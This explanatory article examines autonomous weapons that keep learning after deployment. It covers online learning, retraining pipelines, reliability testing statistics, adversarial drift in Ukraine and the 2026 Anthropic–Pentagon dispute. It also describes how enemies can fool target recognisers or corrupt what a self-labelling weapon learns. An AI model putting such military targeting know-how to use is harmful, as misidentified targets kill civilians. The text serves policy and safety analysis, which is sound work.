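# Weapons that keep learning after deployment: reliability, verification and the case for freezing the model

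## What it means for a weapon to learn after it is deployed

A weapon that learns after deployment contains machine-learned software that keeps changing while soldiers use it. In most weapons with learned software, engineers train, test and install the software beforehand, and its parameters then stay the same until somebody replaces them. Because a mistake can kill the wrong people, whether armed forces could accept a weapon that keeps learning depends on what changes and who checks the change before the weapon next strikes.

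Learning is a separate property from autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A sensor reading that matches a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, triggers the strike. Mines and some of the guns that protect ships from incoming missiles fit that definition, and none of them needs artificial intelligence. A weapon can also contain a lot of learned software while a person decides every shot.

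### Training and use

The learned part of a weapon may do one or more jobs, such as recognising objects in a camera image, tracking an object from frame to frame, steering, planning a route or choosing how to jam a radar. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that AI helps drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, though it cannot yet fully replace the operator. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that Russia's Lancet drone, used widely in Ukraine, reportedly includes AI-based targeting. The risk depends on the job, because a recognition error can send the weapon into a bus, while a poor route may only waste battery.

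Training is a loop, which Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, describes as the gradual approximation of a function from inputs to outputs. In the commonest form, each training example pairs an input (a picture, say) with the right answer, usually supplied by a person. The model, meaning the learned part of the software, produces its own answer. A loss function measures how far that answer lies from the right one, and the training algorithm then changes the model to shrink the gap. In a neural network the things that change are the weights, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour, of which there may be many millions. One step of the usual method is:

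new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction. After many steps, the engineers save the weights in a file and stop training.

In use, the weapon's computer passes a camera image through those weights and gets a score. It doesn't receive the right answer, so it can't measure a loss and adjust the weights to reduce it. A model that stays fixed throughout its application is called frozen, and *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) describes this as the normal arrangement. To train in the field, a weapon would need extra computing power and ground truth (reliable outside knowledge of what an object really was). Ground truth is much harder to get.

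### Four kinds of change that share a name

A hypothetical weapon helps to separate the kinds of change that people call learning. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it, and it is built to recognise air-defence vehicles. Its specification allows at most one wrongful engagement (an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend to attack) in 10,000 encounters. It dives when its recogniser scores an object at 0.90 or higher. If it finds no target, it flies home and goes up again the next day. All of these figures are illustrative.

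On Monday the enemy hangs tyres over its air-defence vehicles, and a vehicle that the munition scored at 0.96 on Sunday now scores 0.55. This is drift, a change in the world that makes what a model encounters less like its training data. A munition with a frozen model flies past the vehicle on Monday and for the rest of the week. The example draws on a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025, recounted in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. In that scenario the enemy put tyres on tanks and friendly sensors stopped recognising them, and the participants went on to discuss updating the software in hours rather than weeks.

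Online learning means changing a model's weights during operation, using data the system collects there. Legal writers also call it in situ learning. Suppose the munition carries a radio receiver as well as a camera. On Tuesday a tyre-covered vehicle switches on its radar. The receiver picks up the signal, and the software treats this as proof that the object in the picture is an air-defence vehicle, then runs a few hundred training steps in flight. The same thing happens on Wednesday and Thursday, and by Friday the tyre-covered vehicle scores 0.92, high enough for the munition to dive at it. A farm lorry loaded with old tyres, which scored 0.10 on Sunday, now scores 0.80, but nobody has measured the change.

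*Learning After Model Deployment* proposes a system that detects when an object belongs to no class it has learned, obtains a label, for instance by asking a human, and then learns the new class on the spot. That label is better than one the system assigns itself, but the weights still change during use.

In retrain and release, training happens away from the weapon. The munition returns with Monday's recordings. On Tuesday software picks out the frames that gave uncertain scores, and an analyst labels them. Engineers train a new version on Wednesday and test it on Thursday against a fixed set of pictures that includes lorries. The test reveals the farm lorry's score, so they add more lorries to the training data and test again. They load the new version into the munition on Saturday. By then the munition has missed the tyre-covered vehicles for five days, but a person has seen the lorry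 problem before it could kill anyone.

A system can be called "online" even if the device in the field never trains itself. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) describes a civilian pipeline of this kind, in which a device sets aside unfamiliar samples, a person labels or checks them, and a cloud computer updates the model and sends it back.

A third kind keeps the weights fixed and changes what the model can look up. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot design in which the parts for sensing, reasoning and acting are built in the laboratory and stay frozen, while a separate memory stores new entries in the field. Adding an entry takes one demonstration and no gradient steps. Military threat libraries, the stored lists of radar signatures that a receiver compares with incoming signals, work on the same general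 principle, and so does a language model that reads new material placed in its context. The munition saves Tuesday's sighting as a compact description in a table. On Wednesday the recogniser uses its weights and also compares each new object with that table, and the tyre-covered vehicle scores 0.93.

The weights file on Wednesday is identical to Sunday's, but the munition now dives on something it ignored on Monday. Freezing the weights therefore does not freeze the behaviour, and a rule that mentions only weights would miss this case. If an intelligence officer writes the entry and a test team checks it before the next flight, the arrangement is close to retrain and release, but if the munition writes the entry in the air and acts on it ten minutes later, most of the problems of online learning return.

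Adaptive control is older and much narrower, using a fixed rule to tune a few parameters. An autopilot compares how fast the drone is rolling with how fast it should roll for a given movement of its control surfaces, and adjusts a setting (a gain) in proportion to the error. On Tuesday ice forms on the munition's wing, and the gain rises from 1.0 to 1.3, within its permitted range of 0.7 to 1.5. On Wednesday the ice has gone and the gain falls back. The tyre-covered vehicle scores 0.55 throughout, because the rule does not affect recognition. Engineers can test one gain across its whole range, and under stated assumptions they can sometimes prove that the aircraft stays stable, but they have no comparable way to test every value that millions of weights might take.

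*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) groups periodic retraining with online learning as ways a system can change after deployment, and calls for monitoring, repeated testing and careful version control. Both kinds of change need these measures, since a retrained model can also be worse than the one it replaces. But someone can test a retrained model before the next engagement. Online learning conflicts with reliability because test results are evidence about the weights that engineers tested, and online learning replaces those weights in the field, where nobody can repeat the tests.

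### One munition or a whole fleet

A loitering munition that finds its target destroys itself, along with anything it learned on that flight and did not transmit. That gives a developer a practical reason to let a fleet share what each unit learns. The usual technique is federated learning, in which each unit trains on its own data and sends a server only its weight changes, so the footage doesn't have to be transmitted. The server combines the changes, often by averaging, and sends the result back to every unit. *Research & Insights*, published by Scaleout, a Swedish company that sells such software, describes a project called FEDAIR in which models update directly on drones, operators' tablets or field command posts.

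Suppose fifty munitions keep learning after deployment. If each learns alone, within days there are fifty different recognisers, and testing one gives only weak evidence about the others. An error, such as learning that tyres mean a target, stays in the munition that learned it. If the munitions' updates are averaged into a shared model, there is only one model to test, and an error learned by one munition shrinks to a fiftieth of its size. But a lesson that most of the fifty learn from the same enemy trick survives the averaging and reaches every munition, including those that never met the trick.

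Federated learning can also run entirely on the ground, with a person approving each version, in which case it is a form of retrain and release. The word "federated" describes where the data stays, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether a weapon changes itself in the air.

### Better aim or a different target

*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), a paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, distinguishes learning that optimises existing behaviour from learning that acquires new behaviour. In its example of optimising, a weapon whose task is to locate and shoot targets learns from experience to aim slightly ahead of a moving one. The weapon gets better at the same goal. Acquiring new behaviour, or modifying, goes beyond greater efficiency at a fixed goal, and the clearest case is a change in what counts as a target. The paper uses the distinction to decide when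 a weapon needs a fresh legal review.

Aiming ahead is an easy case, but the tyres are harder to classify. If the munition's goal is to attack air-defence vehicles, learning to see through the disguise is a better means to the same end, so it counts as optimising. But that goal exists only in the specification and in the commander's intentions. The munition itself contains a rule to dive on whatever scores 0.90 or more, and the set of objects that satisfies the rule has changed. The disguised vehicles now qualify, and the lorry is much closer to qualifying. Described that way, the munition has modified its target. The same training steps can therefore count as optimising or as modifying the target, depending on how broadly the goal is worded.

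For a recogniser, then, it seems safer to ask whether the set of things the weapon would strike has changed, whatever the goal is called. That test would still miss some risks. Suppose the munition learns to circle over road junctions because vehicles pass there. This is optimising on any reading, and the set of things it would strike stays the same, but its encounters rise from 20 to 60 per flight. At one wrongful engagement per 10,000 encounters, the expected number of wrongful engagements triples, from one in 500 flights to about one in 167.

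### What is publicly known about weapons in service

Claims that a weapon "learns" are common, and most can be tested by checking whether its weights file changed between take-off and landing without anyone loading a new one. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of a weapon in service whose weights change this way.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described machine learning of any kind in weapons as "still experimental". That description is out of date. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or unmanned capabilities and mark 14 as deployed. They also object to one influential definition of autonomous weapons, which requires a system to expand its own capabilities beyond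 human expectations without human intervention, because it would exclude most deployed and near-term systems. Their paper is the nearest thing to a survey, but its evidence is indirect, since a weapon could retrain itself in modest ways without meeting that definition. DARPA's *Real Time Machine Learning*, an undated page from the US military's research agency, states more directly that current systems generally train before deployment and cannot adapt to new data in the field.

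Manufacturers use looser language about learning. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) opens by stating that the Aegis naval combat system "learns from every mission", then describes specialists processing downloaded data off the ship to update the weights files. Processing on board is still a goal. The headline of Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* overstates the article, which reports a partnership between Scaleout and AI Verse, a French firm that makes synthetic training images, to train and improve models in the field. The article identifies no weapon that retrains itself in flight.

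Scaleout's accounts conflict. Its brochure *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) says that a drone which loses its signal in mid-mission "continues learning" and that its updates merge automatically when it reconnects. The company's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, was more cautious in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. He said that small platforms typically only run a model in flight, and that a disconnected unit carries on with the last approved version. Retraining and approval happen on the ground or on a more capable computer. He added that onboard learning "exists in research" and that uncontrolled retraining in mid-mission "creates serious assurance problems". His account deserves more weight because it is more specific and because a seller has little reason to invent such a limit.

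*Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026), published on the trade site Army Technology, reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield. The ICRC warns about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack has begun, although its survey of present practice gives no example of such a weapon. A secret programme could still exist. A military that had fielded a learning weapon would have good reason to hide it, because an enemy who knew about it could try to manipulate what it learned.

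## What "works correctly every time" can mean

No machine works correctly every time, so an armed force has to replace the phrase with a requirement that a test could show the weapon fails to meet. The requirement has to specify the event to avoid, the unit of use over which testers count it, the highest acceptable rate, the conditions in which that rate must hold and how sure the buyer wants to be. Over a named region and against named enemy tricks, the loitering munition might be required to make at most one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence, and to dive on at least 70 of every 100 air-defence vehicles it meets. Each object that the munition examines and could attack counts as one encounter. As before, all figures about the munition are illustrative.

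The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, defines both a broad term, "failure", and a narrower one, "unintended engagement". A failure is any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its causes can include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, so a munition fooled by enemy tyres has failed even if its code ran as written. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to target. It also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

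Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The munition's requirement therefore needs its second number, the 70 vehicles in 100. The directive puts no figure on "acceptable". Instead, the Department of Defense makes its under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The wording may soon change because President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

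### Accuracy, reliability, predictability and robustness

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right, and it treats all mistakes alike. Suppose the munition meets 10,000 objects, of which 100 are air-defence vehicles. A recogniser that identified none of them as targets would still be 99% accurate. One that missed 25 of the vehicles and made no other mistakes would be 99.75% accurate. One that found all 100 but also mistook ten lorries for targets would be 99.9% accurate, yet it would cause ten times as many wrongful engagements as the specification allows.

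Reliability, in the engineer's sense used here, is the rate of failures per use. Two weapons can share that rate and still differ in predictability, which is how well people, or the system itself, can tell beforehand when it will fail. For example, two munitions might each make one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters. One errs only at dusk, on lorries carrying long pipes, so a planner can ground it at dusk. The other's errors follow no known pattern. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" as the umbrella term for all these properties. They observe that an AI agent with a 90% success rate can be useful as an assistant, yet unacceptable when it works alone, if nobody can foresee which tasks it will fail.

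The recogniser's own score gives some warning of error if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the recogniser is right. A calibrated score can also show that a threshold is too lax, even one that sounds as cautious as 0.90. If the munition's dives have an average score of 0.96, then 4% of them are at something other than a target. With 75 dives in 10,000 encounters, that makes three wrongful engagements, which is three times the limit.

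Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change. The munition that enemy tyres fooled on Monday lacked it, but it flew past without harming anyone, so its rate of wrongful engagements did not rise. Robustness also depends on the kind of change. Most of the language-model agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with broken tools and reformatted data, but many did worse when someone reworded the instruction.

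"Every time" also suggests consistency, which means giving the same result for the same input. A weapon with a frozen recogniser can be fully consistent and still wrong, mistaking the same farm lorry for a target and attacking it on every pass.

### Why the test needs 30,000 clean trials

Let p be the true chance of a wrongful engagement in one encounter, and suppose that the encounters are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the next. The chance that a single encounter goes well is 1 − p. For n encounters in a row:

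chance of no failure = (1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, and treats any higher value as ruled out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

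p ≈ 3/n

To bring this upper limit down to one in 10,000, n has to be about 30,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). By that formula, the munition needs 29,956 trials without a failure for a limit of one in 10,000, 2,995 for one in 1,000 and 299 for one in 100.

A munition that errs three times in 10,000 encounters would still get through 10,000 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, so a clean run of that length supports only the weaker claim that the error rate is below three in 10,000. Requiring zero failures also rejects many good weapons. A munition whose true rate is exactly one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials, and one with a tenth of that rate still fails about a quarter of the time. If one failure occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs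 roughly 47,000 trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for tests in which some failures are expected. The formula requires about 77,000 trials for a munition whose true rate is half the permitted one.

At 20 encounters per flight, 30,000 trials take 1,500 flights. That is expensive but possible, provided the trials are independent. A circling drone can film one lorry for 1,000 frames, but those frames are much closer to one trial than to 1,000. Testers who film 300 lorries 100 times each have 30,000 pictures, but may have shown little more than that the munition errs on at most one lorry in 100.

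### Trials that resemble real use

A weapon's failure rate depends on where it is used. Suppose the recogniser mistakes one in ten lorries carrying tyres for an air-defence vehicle and makes no other errors. On a test range where such lorries make up one in 1,000 encounters, the munition makes one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters, which exactly meets its standard. In a farming district where they make up one in 20, the munition, with the same weights, makes one wrongful engagement in 200. The rate is higher because the district has a different mixture of objects from the test range, even though neither the software nor the test was faulty.

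If testers know the new mixture, they can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes sorting test cases into classes and re-weighting the results by how often each class is expected to occur in use. For the munition, that means multiplying the error rate for tyre-laden lorries by one in 20 instead of one in 1,000. Re-weighting can't provide an error rate for a class that nobody tested, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create one. The Department of Defense therefore asks for "sufficient confidence" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. A formula for independent trials doesn't supply that confidence, because the enemy can choose which cases the weapon encounters.

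### How far testing can go

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical flight control requirement, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for a failure.

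Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether engineers could test a system, repair it and extrapolate from the improving trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. They calculated that if this trend continued to the required level, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Showing that a learning weapon improves with each mission therefore doesn't replace measuring how reliable it has become. Their calculations also assume a constant chance of failure per input. They note that a system would need even more testing if that chance changed over time, as it does in a weapon that changes its own weights.

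The munition's standard is much less demanding. At 20 encounters per flight hour, one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters comes to two per 1,000 hours, which falls in what Butler and Finelli call the low-reliability range. They also accepted that testers can sometimes verify even extreme reliability targets if a system receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. For a system that receives one input a month, testing would take 16 days at a tenth of a second per test. The munition shares some of this advantage because a computer can show it recorded encounters much faster than it would meet them in flight, but someone still has to establish what each recorded object was.

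Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about extreme targets in an article also published in 1993. They argued that testing, good engineering practice and redundant design each support claims only up to a point, and that even all three together fell short of some real requirements by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they judged that conclusion still valid but corrected a common misreading, that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing had meanwhile made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt now concerned the simulator and the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. For the munition, 30,000 simulated lorries are therefore useful only to the extent that they cause the same recognition errors as real ones.

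Later replies have mostly narrowed the problem. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, present a tool that proves a program behaves correctly over whole regions of its inputs and then samples only the rest, which on suitable programs needs up to a hundred times fewer runs. The tool handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and fairly simple arithmetic, which are much simpler than a neural network that processes camera images.

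Another approach gives credit for prior evidence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), an assessor starts with a justified probability that the software has no faults, set at 0.9 in one illustration, and raises it as the software runs without failure. This suits a short program built with great care, but offers little for an image recogniser, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. Strigini (2025) told a workshop that writing out the probabilistic argument can expose a claim as outlandish, and that a more modest version may then be provable with the right evidence. One wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters is a modest claim of this kind, but even if it can be proved, it may not be strict enough to accept. Littlewood and Strigini treat the choice of a looser requirement as a social and political decision about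 risk.

### Why a good average is not enough

An average doesn't show how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that most failures of AI agents are benign while some are catastrophic. If the munition misses a vehicle, it may get another chance, but nobody can undo a strike on a bus. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint, since a system that behaves safely 99% of the time could still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *R-BED* likewise holds that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. This rule is more persuasive as a ban on trade-offs, under which destroying ten extra air-defence vehicles shouldn't offset hitting one bus in the same score, than as a literal ban, which would forbid almost any weapon because every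 weapon carries some chance of killing the wrong person.

The average also hides who bears the risk. On the test range, the munition's overall rate was one in 10,000, but for the driver of a tyre-laden lorry it was one in ten. A fairer standard would set a limit for each class of civilian object as well as for the total. This requires more testing, because the 3/n rule applies to each class separately. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 for tyre-laden lorries takes 30,000 encounters with them, and testers will never finish if they wait for these to happen by chance.

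Copies of one model make the same mistakes. If two soldiers each independently misidentify a certain lorry one time in 100, both will be wrong one time in 10,000. Two munitions with identical weights that see nearly the same picture will tend to be wrong together, so the chance that both misidentify the lorry stays close to one in 100, and the second munition is almost no check on the first. Unless somebody has demonstrated independence, *R-BED* advises assuming that the chance of two controls both failing is as high as the smaller of their separate chances. Using different software in the second munition helps less than one would hope, since Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

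In a fleet of 1,000 munitions, shared errors leave the expected number of wrongful engagements unchanged but make them happen in clusters. The fleet might fly for months without one and then strike 40 lorries on the first morning of the harvest. One advantage of shared errors is that engineers who find the fault can correct it in every copy, but they would still have to test the correction, and it would come too late to prevent those 40 strikes.

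### Whether "better than a human" is enough

Soldiers also kill the wrong people, and no weapon is perfect. If a soldier would make one wrongful engagement in 1,000 encounters and the munition makes one in 10,000, rejecting the munition as unsafe would get more people killed. This argument rules out any demand for zero errors. Using the soldier as the standard also makes testing easier, because about 3,000 trials without a wrongful engagement would show that the munition is no worse.

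But the comparison depends on which human is chosen. A tired gunner with ten seconds to decide sets a much weaker standard than an analyst with an hour, a second camera angle and a colleague to consult. To compare fairly, testers would have to put people and munitions through the same encounters with the same information, and give the people every option they would have in practice, including holding fire and asking for another look.

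A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per encounter than soldiers do, in a fair comparison, can still cause more wrongful deaths in total, because cheap munitions can examine far more objects. If soldiers examine 1,000 objects in a month and make one wrongful engagement, munitions with a tenth of that error rate will make two if they examine 20,000. The munitions' mistakes are also more likely to repeat across a whole army at once, although soldiers who share bad intelligence or bad orders can err together too. "Better than a human" is therefore a reasonable minimum where a human could do the job, but the buyer also needs limits on total harm and on clustered errors. The comparison applies only to the version tested, so a weapon that changes its own weights would have to be compared with humans again.

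### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the reliability of AI for weapons became the subject of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He supported the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that,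 without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgment of professional troops. The Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve reliability. In remarks carried by WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, Amodei spoke of a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that developers have not solved.

The Pentagon's reply barely addressed the technical claim. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons "without human involvement" but would not let any company dictate the limits, according to AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, pointed to the department's long-standing regulations on autonomy (Breaking Defense, 2026). On a podcast summarised in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer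 Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the acceptable level of autonomy depends on the risk. A human operator with 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, he said, and an autonomous interceptor in space would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also described a laser that shoots down drones while the soldiers on a base sleep. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for such cases, but he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. By early March, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary had designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Fortune (2026).

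Michael's examples are reasonable, but they don't answer Amodei. There are almost no civilians in space for an interceptor to hit, so a recogniser that would be unacceptable over a town might be good enough there. That supports judging reliability separately for each use, which is hard to do under a contract that permits every lawful use in advance. Such a contract leaves the judgement to the department's own testers, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds.

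Neither man gave a failure rate. The closest measurement comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of office-style work. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The newer models' confidence matched their accuracy better and they broke fewer rules, but their results were not much more consistent from one run to the next. This fits Amodei's claim, but tasks such as customer service are very different from targeting, and the tests were far too small to show whether a model meets the standard a weapon would need. The larger set had 165 tasks, so by the 3/n rule a perfect run would show only that a model fails on no more than about one task in 55.

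Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomy policy, did not object to Anthropic's position, but he complained in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. Amodei's explanation of the term would include some ship-defence guns that have worked for decades without a frontier model. His judgement concerns large general-purpose models such as Claude, and it leaves open whether a small recogniser trained and tested for one job could meet a standard of one in 10,000.

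## Enemies that adapt: the reason to keep learning and the danger in it

A frozen model's test results apply to the conditions in which its test images were collected. Those conditions keep changing after the model stops learning, and in a war the enemy causes much of the change on purpose. This drift is the best reason for wanting a weapon that learns in use.

### How the world moves away from the training data

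A recogniser's training examples carry two kinds of information, which statisticians write as a product:

P(image and object) = P(image) × P(object, given the image)

Two things can change after deployment: how often each kind of picture turns up, and what a picture of that kind usually shows. Snow, fog, a new camera angle or a move from forest to steppe changes the first. The loitering munition then gets pictures unlike those it trained on, although an air-defence vehicle under snow is still an air-defence vehicle. New equipment and new habits can change the second. If farmers start hanging anti-drone nets on their tractors, a net is no longer a reliable sign of an army vehicle, and the model misclassifies pictures it used to get right. Adding snowy pictures to the training set fixes the first problem. The second is harder to fix because the old examples are now misleading, and engineers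 have to find and remove them.

Ukraine's defence ministry ran into ordinary drift early in the war. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from a Washington research institute, describes how a volunteer team called Avengers trained models in 2022 on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. The models lost much of their use after Russian forces left northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped moving freely along roads in most areas, although nobody had tried to defeat the cameras. The team turned to drone footage, which had different viewpoints, resolutions and object sizes.

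Drift caused by an enemy is worse than drift caused by weather because it concentrates on the model's weak points. Soldiers notice which of their vehicles survive and copy what those crews did, and each repair to the model gives them a reason to look for another weakness. According to CSIS, both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage, and Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their recognisers on new footage in response.

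Choosing to leave a model unchanged can also kill the wrong people as conditions drift. Of the arguments for learning, this is the one its critics should take most seriously. Suppose that in spring the munition just met its standard of one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters. By autumn a tenth of all tractors carry nets, the munition mistakes one netted tractor in 50 for a target, and tractors make up one encounter in 20. That adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02, or one more wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters, so the rate has doubled even though the software hasn't changed.

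### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recogniser that failed outside its training conditions, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and it performed well, though Simpson gave no figure. They then gave it data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. This time it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence that it was right was 90%.

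The 90% was the model's own estimate of its accuracy, though people sometimes retell this as a fall from 90% accuracy to 25%. That estimate is more worrying than the 25%, because a weapon would stop diving if its recogniser's confidence fell along with its accuracy, whereas one using this recogniser would have carried on. If the model had kept learning in use and treated its confident answers as correct, it would have trained on three mistakes for every right answer. Simpson blamed the training data. He gave no sample size, and one experimental program is little evidence about recognisers in general.

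Newer figures are less dramatic. The Air Force Times reported in 2026, using Pentagon data published in 2024, that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) cites a 2025 ministry figure that Avengers, now part of the ministry's Delta battlefield system, found about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams. The three figures can't be ranked against each other, because each counts different objects in different footage.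 None includes the number of false alarms, which matters most for wrongful engagements.

### How fast the war in Ukraine changes

The argument for learning on board depends on the enemy changing tactics faster than engineers can test and install a new version, because a frozen model would then always be out of date.

Suppose the munition finds 70 of every 100 air-defence vehicles with a current model and 20 after the enemy adopts a new disguise. If the enemy changes disguise every 30 days and engineers take five days to retrain and release the model, the munition finds 62 in 100 on average. If the disguise changes every six days, the average drops to 28. At that pace, a munition that could learn each disguise correctly in half a day would find 66. Engineers who cut their time to retrain and release from five days to two would raise the average to 53, so most of the gain comes from faster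 updates, wherever the learning happens.

Estimates of how quickly the enemy adapts in Ukraine range from weeks to months. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), written testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Patt said a new weapon peaks for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and a radio lasts about three months before somebody has to reprogram or replace it. Defense One (2024) quoted him as giving three weeks for radios. Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone training project, said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* (September 2026) that the technology at the front can change within several months. These estimates measure different things, and some come from people arguing for faster procurement, but none suggests that countermeasures routinely appear within a single flight.

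Repairs can be quick too. When Russia jammed the Starlink satellite network in 2022, SpaceX changed the software within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon not prepared for software updates at the speed of war* (2022). That year, new Russian camouflage and decoys also confused the image-recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. West, Keene and colleagues report in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* that soldiers sent new pictures to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model and issued a patch within days. CSIS found that Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to gather recordings of a new drone before its engineers update every station remotely.

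Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop*, say that a soldier can send a manufacturer a 15-second video of a fault and, in ideal conditions, get a patch within days, but that slower companies wait for their own quality-assurance cycles. Patt, drawing on Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% "efficiency", against less than 20% for units that depended on companies. The comparison isn't controlled, since units with programmers may also have better pilots. Even at face value, it shows only the benefit of having people change software between flights.

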